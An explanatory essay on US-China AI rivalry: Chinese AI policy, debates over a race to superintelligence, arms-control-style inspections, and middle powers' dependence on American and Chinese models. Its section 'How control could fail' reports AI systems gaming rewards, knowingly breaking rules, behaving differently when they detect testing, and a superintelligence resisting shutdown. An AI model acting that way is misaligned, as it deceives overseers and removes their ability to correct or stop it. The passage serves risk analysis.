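Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users. Its Chinese founders moved the company's headquarters to Singapore, shut down its operations in China and turned to overseas customers. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

Chinese regulators began a review almost at once. In March 2026 the authorities barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The law firm O'Melveny noted that the order was a single sentence, gave no reasons, and named the Manus "project" instead of a company, apparently to reach the business behind the Singapore registration.

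Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, inferred China's likely reasons for banning Meta's takeover of Manus in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Engineers had developed much of Manus's technology in China, so transferring it abroad may have needed an export licence. Its systems reportedly relied on data connected to China. Regulators probably saw the company's move to Singapore as an attempt to escape them, and did not want a leading Chinese AI company to strengthen an American rival. Zhou believes this is the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under security rules from 2021.

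China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), defended the decision by arguing that clear security boundaries reassure foreign investors. But investors cannot learn where those boundaries are from a one-sentence order. The better defence is that the United States does much the same. Zhou compares the Chinese review with that of CFIUS, the American committee that can stop foreigners from buying sensitive companies. Few people would expect CFIUS to let a Chinese company buy a leading American AI developer.

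A company that loses a security review has more recourse in the United States than in China. In 2014 an American appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order against it. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, security decisions are final. The ban on the founders' travel also affects the right to leave any country, which the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. Because China has not ratified the Covenant, the authorities did not have to justify the ban to a UN committee.

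Manus survived, and in October its parent company, Butterfly Effect, raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Beijing kept the technology out of American ownership without destroying the company. But Chinese founders who hope to sell to an American buyer now have a reason to start their companies abroad, a longer-term drawback that is harder to see.

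### An offer to other countries

China aims its proposals for governing AI largely at countries that have little AI of their own. At the Shanghai conference, Xi announced the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier and which is based in the city. Twenty-nine countries signed as founding members. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, AI centres run jointly with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

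The training offer is small, at about eight places a year for each of the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77. Free models are probably worth much more to countries in India's position. Xinhua reports that China's open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times in total.

Xi's proposals do not require countries to renounce the use of AI for repression, as Amodei's coalition would. He wants countries to agree on rules and technical standards through the United Nations while respecting the "diversity of world civilizations". A government that fears American pressure may welcome this, but its critics at home may notice that the respect is owed to the state rather than to them.

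### General intelligence or general use

Published Chinese policy is mostly about adding AI to existing activities, whereas the American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI wanted the United States to reach AGI before China. The State Council's August 2025 "AI+" policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target of above 70% penetration for AI agents and "smart terminals" by 2027, and above 90% by 2030. Smart terminals include internet-connected cars, AI phones, robots and wearable devices. By 2035, China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy".

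These targets refer only to devices and agents, though people sometimes quote them as if AI would run 70% of the economy. The State Council did not say whether the percentage is of people, companies or machines. A new phone with a built-in assistant might count. Follow-up policies set out the practical work. Under the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), for example, officials will select 1,000 model companies for others to copy.

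Official documents do mention AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, said that the country should attach importance to developing it. In the 2026 Five-Year Plan the government commits to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina, calls this a modest mention, noting that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI and that the government's 2026 work report left it out. She does not discuss the plan's list of brain-science projects, which includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Planners also want to study the feasibility of ultra-large computing clusters, which would be useful for training frontier models for any purpose.

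This evidence suggests that the leadership mainly wants AI in wide use and is keeping AGI as a longer-term option. A secret AGI programme is possible, but it would need many of the advanced chips that Chinese companies are already short of. Companies can also pursue AGI without an order from the state. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to build it, and the new plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approaches.

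A government that wants AI in every factory can more easily tolerate being some months behind the best models than one that expects superintelligence to settle the balance of power. China's leaders still see themselves as competing. Chorzempa found the Five-Year Plan full of calls to "accelerate". In it, the leaders write of securing the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", language he compares to the White House's.

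## The case against racing

Several Western researchers think Washington has mistaken China's desire to compete in AI for a sprint to AGI. They add that American technology companies spread the idea of a sprint because it helped them win contracts and fend off regulation. Other critics argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous, even for the winner, that the United States should try to avoid one no matter how eager China was.

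### Whether China is sprinting

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He thinks the AI+ policy fits that habit. China's main planning agency, writing in the state newspaper People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gain from such technologies by using them, which is a different aim from being first to a decisive invention.

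Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Z.ai has raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese state has made no concerted move to bring computing power under central control, which a government programme to build AGI would need to do. Prominent Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world.

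Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that neither country has yet adopted secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. They doubt that even Washington was racing consistently, since it had let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A month after they wrote, Washington tightened its chip rules again.

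This is good evidence of what the Chinese state has published and spent, but a weaker guide to what China will do next. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI-safety consultancy in Beijing, says Chinese developers have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on scale. If scarcity is holding them back, they may sprint once they have the chips. The planned national network of pooled data centres would also give the state more central control over computing.

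The comparison also sets a Chinese state plan against the ambitions of American companies. The US government has not started a Manhattan Project for AGI either. American companies are the ones racing, and some Chinese companies want to join them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026 and that it almost matched the leading American models.

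Some writers who dislike the word "race" still use it for the United States and China. In *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that most states are wrong to think they are in a race. But he calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because he thinks superior models, computing power and talent will help decide which of them leads the world. His argument depends on whether a lead in those areas lasts.

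Belief in a race can also help bring one about. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, focuses less on whether the idea is accurate than on its power to fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America saw a small example in July 2025, when the White House published its Action Plan while she was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

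### Who spread the story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and three co-authors, traces the history of the story that the US and China are in an AI race. One of the four, a journalist, presented much of the paper's evidence in Transformer, a publication that another of the four edits.

The early lobbying was largely about money. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's annual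 request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, though generals also had their own reasons to want AI.

Companies later used the same story against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When OpenAI advised the White House on the Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It backs candidates who favour the industry and opposes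 policies it thinks would help China.

People could use the story of a race with China to argue for opposite policies, as Anthropic and Nvidia did in their dispute over chip sales. Samm Sacks described the general rule in Washington as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

The warning about China could be true even though companies profit from it, and some of the people giving it plainly believe it. But the lobbying record is a reason to check the claims about China independently, and those checks have mostly contradicted the claim that its government is leading a sprint for AGI.

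The critics have ties of their own. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that focuses on global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. It paid for the think-tank work at CSET and the RAND Corporation, and for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The article's author was therefore criticising a policy that the magazine's main funder had helped to build, which is to the magazine's credit. But a foundation focused on catastrophic risk is also likely to support people who think a race is dangerous.

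### A reason not to regulate

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that wants tighter regulation of technology companies, argued in 2023 that the race had become a pretext. Once politicians treat AI as a strategic national asset, they start to see the companies that make it the same way, and any rule that costs those companies money seems to help China. The institute found this reasoning in arguments about competition law, privacy and subsidies.

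The technology industry has cited competition with China to oppose antitrust measures. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he was ready to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four antitrust bills would endanger national security, partly because one would force American companies to share data with foreign ones. Twelve former senior defence and intelligence officials then signed a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.

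A vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned in 2022 that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back in "a global race with China". The institute replied that such warnings rest on a caricature of China. It pointed out that China has a growing body of data-protection law, that Chinese regulators had pursued Alibaba and Tencent under competition law, and that residents had objected to facial recognition in their housing estates. It also acknowledged that the Chinese state watches its people closely, and that some analysts see the competition cases as a way of bringing private companies into line.

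Public subsidies meant to reduce the dominance of large AI companies could instead increase it. The national security commission under Eric Schmidt warned that AI was becoming too concentrated in a few large companies. Officials then planned a shared computing service for researchers, partly to spread access, but the AI Now Institute expected the service to rent its machines from the same companies. In a later discussion of the "arms race", AI Now added that when economic and security goals merge, American AI companies gain the patronage of their own government, and perhaps of others.

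AI Now's argument works best against people who cite China to oppose regulation in general. Every rule has some drawback, so if any drawback were reason enough to reject a rule during a race, every rule would be rejected. The argument is weaker against a specific claim, such as that a certain licensing scheme would delay new models by six months and that six months would matter. Someone making that claim has to defend the estimate, and AI Now would have to answer it.

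### The Manhattan trap

There is a case against racing even if the hawks are right about China, or soon will be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant almost everything that Aschenbrenner assumes, including that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care about their survival above all. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating.

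A decisive advantage would have to arrive suddenly. If AI raised military power gradually, rivals would have time to build their own systems or interfere, and nobody would get far enough ahead. So anyone who expects one should also expect AI to improve extremely fast around the time it overtakes people.

A rival that expected to lose everything might attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman identify only three situations in which it would not. The rival might fail to see the danger, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. It might not know about the project, though enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or it might still expect to win, which would mean the race was close, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a lead comfortable enough to leave time for safety work.

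The next danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is in general, but they argue that the hawks' assumptions make it both worse and more likely. It is worse because a machine able to defeat the strongest armies could also defeat the country that built it. It is more likely because methods that control one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one, and a sudden leap would leave little time to find new methods. Competition would shorten that time further.

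Even a controlled superintelligence would put enormous power in the hands of the few people giving it orders. A race would make this worse because the project would move quickly and in secret, leaving the public and the courts little chance to set limits. Amodei shares this fear about democracies but thinks law can contain the danger. Katzke and Futerman doubt that law can restrain people who command something stronger than the rest of the state.

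### How control could fail

Rendall and colleagues explain how a developer might lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour they want. They can check what a system does but learn little about why, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. A system can also find ways to earn the reward that its designers did not foresee, and some systems have knowingly broken rules to do so. Testing catches only some of these problems, because recent models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

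Such failures are a nuisance in a chatbot, and its operator can switch it off. A superintelligent system would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, whatever its goal, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. It might also harm people without hating them, by using resources they depend on. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The figure shows that the worry extends beyond a few campaigners, though researchers have no special skill in forecasting.

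Racing adds to the risk by taking time and money from safety research, discouraging the two countries from doing that research together, and keeping the dangers out of public debate. It also gives the least careful competitor the most influence, since one reckless project could cause a catastrophe. Eric Schmidt himself later warned with two co-authors that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

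Advocates of American leadership reply that a lead gives the United States room to be cautious. Recent events partly support this. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei promised to slow Anthropic's work on its most advanced models to understand the dangers better, and OpenAI and other American companies pledged similar measures, The Straits Times reported. The government has been less willing to slow down. At the September summit Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and cited it as a reason for not opening up to China, CBS News reported. If he is right, the United States already has the buffer that Aschenbrenner wanted.

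Much of this disagreement is about whether AI's makers will be able to control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) compares people who expect superintelligence to give its owner dominance with people who expect it to cause human extinction. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. A third camp expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the balance of power. The Manhattan trap argument doesn't apply to that camp, or to anyone who, like David Sacks, measures victory by market share. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. In practice the same companies pursue both, often with the same data centres.

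### Why both sides might race anyway

Two governments could agree with all of this and still race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it could build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. A government that cares only about its survival will prefer the 10% risk and build. But if inspections persuaded it that the chance of China building superintelligence was only 5%, it would hold back.

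Game theorists call this kind of situation a trust dilemma. The table uses Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by holding back if China holds back (10 against 2) and by racing if China races (1 against 0). The same is true for China. Both would much rather be in the top left cell, where both hold back, but if each expects the other to race, they end up in the bottom right, where both race and neither gains by stopping alone.

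Let *p* be the United States' estimate of the chance that China holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so the United States needs to put the chance above one in nine, or about 11%. At 5%, racing is worth 1.05 and restraint 0.5, so the United States races. If a trusted check raised its confidence to 50%, restraint would be worth 5 and racing 1.5, so even a check that missed a great deal could change the decision.

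That low threshold depends on the numbers. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be a lasting catastrophe might score it at −10 instead of 0, and the United States would then need to be 58% sure that China would hold back. If winning alone were also worth 9 instead of 2, it would need to be 92% sure, and a check would have to be nearly perfect. If winning alone were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever China did. Many hawks have this situation in mind. It is the prisoner's dilemma, in which confidence that the other side is holding back only makes cheating more attractive. A check would still help, but only by exposing cheating early enough for the other side to respond before anyone had won.

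So the argument depends on how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman rate this outcome low because the winner would have risked war, loss of control and tyranny at home. Aschenbrenner rates it much higher because he thinks a free country that won could be trusted with the result.

Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed model of the same choice, in which a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe and a state that pauses gives up speed. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far apart the two states are, and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. When both fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing a treaty. When they fear it less and are almost level, both race. In between, they face a trust dilemma like the one above. In another case, the leader would rather pause but the follower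 races, because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. If the United States were the leader in that case, pausing alone would not stop China from racing.

The 15% is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5%, while between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something nearly as bad. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which is led by Max Tegmark and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of AI is growing, which makes a pause more likely, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was provably safe. But in their model governments' fears are the ones that matter, and in autumn 2026 Trump called the warnings a hoax.

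### Whether the other side would stop

Amodei replies that the autocracies will not stop, so a pause would only hand them the lead. His own slowdown partly tested this claim. He asked Washington to coordinate international safety work because Chinese companies might not follow. According to The Straits Times, Beijing called his essay "fearmongering" and accused American laboratories of "malicious competition".

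A hawk could take that as proof, but Amodei repeated his call to deny China chips in the same essay. Chinese officials had little reason to treat it as an offer, since he was asking China to accept both a chip cutoff and a slowdown. Nobody has yet offered China an agreement under which both sides stop, so its answer is unknown.

The two governments held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where officials compared their views of its risks. The Chinese side also protested against American restrictions, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and easy for both sides to make, but it covered one of the worst things that could go wrong.

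The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in Washington in September 2026 has no announced starting date. Neither government has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had led the preparations, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Earlier that year Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

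The Shenzhen summit nine days later produced warm words but no major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the presidents promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for their "strategic stability". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested that the two sides might build trust by starting with something easier, such as farm trade.

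A working hotline would be useful even if both countries kept racing. Security specialists worry that an AI agent acting on its own might get into a nuclear command system, or launch a cyberattack that the victim mistakes for a deliberate one. A quick warning over the hotline might prevent a retaliation that nobody wanted. The two governments could also cooperate to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Neither step requires them to trust each other about superintelligence.

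Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations should agree to keep AI under human control at all times. Britain will hold the presidency of the Group of 20 in 2027, and his office said it would use the role to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, outside checks, beneficial uses, and openness about dangers and accidents. The compact is still a proposal and has no text. The Group of 20 includes the United States and China, but it cannot enforce what its members sign.

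### What checking would require

Neither the incident channel nor the proposed compact would stop anyone from building superintelligence. An agreement that did would need inspections. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explain why inspections often fail. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is keeping its word, but if they see too much they learn military secrets. Agreements work best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and isn't deeply integrated into the economy, and AI in general meets neither condition.

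Katzke and Futerman think states could tell whether a rival was building superintelligence. Such a project would need the largest data centres in the world, which satellites can see, and a state could keep those centres apart from the computers that run its military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into the chips could supplement the satellite images.

They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train models with much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available machines. A more immediate problem is that a data centre training next year's commercial model looks the same from above as one training something far more dangerous, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. Monitoring devices in the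 chips could show this, but Chinese regulators, who already suspected Nvidia's H20 of containing backdoors, would be very unlikely to accept an American device designed to report on them.

Rendall and colleagues therefore put more hope in sharing safety research, which needs no inspectors. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misfired Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too. A country that learned how to control advanced AI could publish its methods for the same reason, without waiting for a treaty. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an army or a police force, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

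## The case for depending on neither power

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to cooperate on AI safety, most other countries would still buy AI from one or both of them. Many politicians in Europe and India, and in middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, see that dependence as the main danger, whoever is ahead. A country can lose access even when its supplier is not hostile. In June 2026, an American order that had nothing to do with India cut Indian companies off from Anthropic's best models. A supplier could also threaten a cut-off to win a dispute over trade or territory, and China has that power too. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, warns that Beijing's hold on raw materials, magnets and batteries could stall the makers of robots and other AI devices in the United States and allied countries.

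Dependence on foreign models also affects what people read. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) attributes South Korea's push for its own models partly to an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4. The model described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islands that South Korea holds and considers its own, as disputed between Japan and South Korea. The answer was accurate, since Japan claims the islands. A government may want its own model to protect a language or legal system, but it may also want one that repeats the official line.

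### After the Fable 5 shutdown

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June gave no details of its security concern, and the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the software flaws its model had found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic has an interest in playing down a weakness in its product. But the government had given even Anthropic only verbal evidence, so it was unlikely to explain the order to a hospital in Britain.

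European politicians who agree on little else reacted similarly. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology can be switched off overnight. Al Carns, who had resigned as Britain's armed forces minister that week, complained that British hospitals had been trying out the model. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wanted access to Fable 5 restored and called for faster work on Dutch models. The Armenian news site mitk.am collected these responses in *«Զարթոնքի կոչ». Եվրոպան արձագանքում է Anthropic-ի կողմից իր Fable 5 և Mythos* (2026).

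The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. In an action plan on 7 July, it later conceded that companies outside the EU develop most frontier AI and that opaque decisions often determine who can use it (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

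By then foreign customers had Fable 5 back. The Commerce Department had dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic accepted security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The shutdown was brief, but Washington's intervention was not limited to one company, and the customers who had lost access took no part in settling the terms of the model's return.

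### How much independence is feasible

Tanner and colleagues found that almost no country can control the whole AI stack, and China is the most likely exception. Rhodium Group considers it the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency, since even American dominance in AI chips depends on factories and suppliers in Asia and Europe.

Tanner and colleagues also rank countries by the number of layers in which they lead. The European Union ranks close to the United States and China, leading in every layer except computing hardware. This overstates Europe's position, because several countries can "lead" the same layer with very different shares of it. Judith Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing at 5% and America's at more than 75%.

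Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence". A government would examine each layer of the stack to find where a cut-off would do the most harm, then fix the weaknesses it can afford to fix. For the rest, it would line up second suppliers and insist on technical standards that make switching easy. In June, a bank whose software could run on several models would have lost an afternoon, while one that relied entirely on Fable 5 might have lost weeks.

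The two ratios that Clancy and Naugle propose show how much the answer depends on what a government counts. Take an imaginary middle power that uses as much computing as 200,000 advanced chips provide:

| Where the computing comes from | Chips |
|---|---|
| Data centres at home, domestic owners | 60,000 |
| Data centres at home, American owners | 60,000 |
| Rented from data centres abroad | 80,000 |

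The country's sovereignty score for computing is 60,000 ÷ 200,000, or 0.30, if control means ownership, and 0.60 if control means having the machines on its own soil, where its police and courts can reach them.

Clancy and Naugle count models by generation, since an older model may be much less capable than a newer one. Suppose the country uses ten models from the last three generations: one it built itself, five American ones it reaches over the internet, and four Chinese open-weight ones it has downloaded. Its score for models is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10, if only the model it built counts as controlled. The score is 0.50 if the downloaded models count too, which is reasonable as long as the country has chips to run them. If all the models of the newest generation are American and hosted abroad, its score for that generation is zero under both ways of counting.

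Perversely, the ratio also rises when a country loses foreign-controlled computing. If a foreign order stopped the rented computing, the ratio would rise from 0.30 to 60,000 ÷ 120,000, or 0.50. If the American-owned data centres at home then shut down as well, it would reach a perfect 1, although the country would have lost 70% of its original computing.

### Build, rent or pool

If the imaginary country built data centres for another 100,000 chips under domestic ownership, its computing score would rise to 160,000 ÷ 300,000, or 0.53. Few countries can build on that scale. By late 2025 the government of India, a country of 1.4 billion people, had gathered about 38,000 chips for researchers and start-ups to rent at subsidised prices. Almost all the chips were foreign designs, so India would still need a foreign supplier to replace them.

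Pooling would leave each country's score at 0.30, but four such countries with 60,000 chips each would together have 240,000 and could train a model that none of them could train alone. After the shutdown, Gitta Kutyniok of the University of Munich called for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in models and chip design. But Airbus, which European governments launched in 1970, did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Jonas Geiping, who researches AI in Tübingen, said in the same collection of expert comments that the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, had fallen far behind in two years, and that Europe lacked the large data centres and power generation a new contender would need.

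Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute therefore thinks Europe should stop trying to match models like Fable 5 and secure access to them by contract, offering investment in data centres as an incentive and keeping credible trade threats in reserve. Dada, a German venture investor, wants Europe to support its own laboratories as well as secure access to foreign models. She wants European governments to make it easier for those laboratories to raise money, including from pension funds. Because the laboratories may still fail, she also wants governments to join other middle powers in bargaining for access. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need, Japan makes much of the other chipmaking equipment, and Canada, France and Norway have plentiful energy. A joint threat from these countries might move Washington even if one country's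 advantage did not.

The threat would be hard to carry out. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the United States can put pressure on the Netherlands at least as easily as the reverse. Japan and South Korea also rely on American troops for their defence, and would hesitate to start a trade fight over access to an AI model. The threat is more believable when the demands are smaller, such as advance notice of a cut-off or time to switch suppliers.

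Dada also wants Europe's share of AI computing to reach 20% within five years. If the world's total tripled in that time, Europe would need twelve times what it has today. She expects American companies to build much of it, with Europe getting guaranteed access to frontier models in return. That computing would add nothing to Europe's sovereignty under the stricter version of Clancy and Naugle's measure. She is betting that a company with billions of dollars' worth of machines in Europe would think harder before cutting Europeans off, though Anthropic had no choice about doing so in June.

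### The American package

Washington's offer to these countries is the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI Exports Program, after Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Groups of companies assemble packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and the department selects packages for a menu that American diplomats present to foreign buyers. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the selected packages can get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

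The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the conditions. An American company must lead each group. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a category that excludes Chinese companies, as Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) points out. Chinese open-weight models are also excluded.

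A foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the models only as a "National Champion Enterprise", an exception that officials grant case by case and only for packages sold in the company's own country. Under this exception, Mistral's models could go into a package for France but not into one for Germany or Kenya. This is a serious drawback for Europeans who hope to pool their efforts.

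The programme also does little about the risk that worries them most. A place on the menu does not guarantee an export licence, even for the first delivery. On 16 November, the day it named the first groups, the Commerce Department also extended its chip licence rules to five countries in South-East Asia and Latin America, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

Industry filed 78 applications, and the department chose 33 groups under 19 lead companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Selection brings government support, not a contract, so these numbers measure what American companies want to sell. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the programme might just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A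 second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets sellers offer only the layers a buyer wants, which may suit countries that want American chips without American models.

Gulf states have bargained with Washington directly. On 23 November the United States agreed to allow up to 300,000 advanced chips into Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 for data centres that American companies will run there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar would score about 0.33 on ownership of this computing. American officials will monitor who enters the buildings, who uses the chips remotely and who the customers are, even for QAI's third, though the announcement mentions no conditions on human rights.

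Qatar has about three million people, and its state company alone could end up with more than twice as many chips as the Indian government had gathered for its public pool. A small state with money and good relations with Washington can get a great deal of AI power, though not much sovereignty. Data centres also need defending. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone attacks on them as a sign that they have become military targets.

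### The Chinese alternative

Rhodium Group finds that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, became more attractive after the Fable 5 shutdown because they are cheap and cannot be withdrawn. Companies are settling on a mix of expensive frontier models for the hardest work and cheap open ones for routine tasks.

Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. This figure overstates their use, since one company's automated systems may download the same model thousands of times. In a more careful comparison in November 2025, researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads over the previous year, slightly ahead of American developers at just under 16%. That count is now a year old and covers only open models, leaving out the closed American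 systems that most people use.

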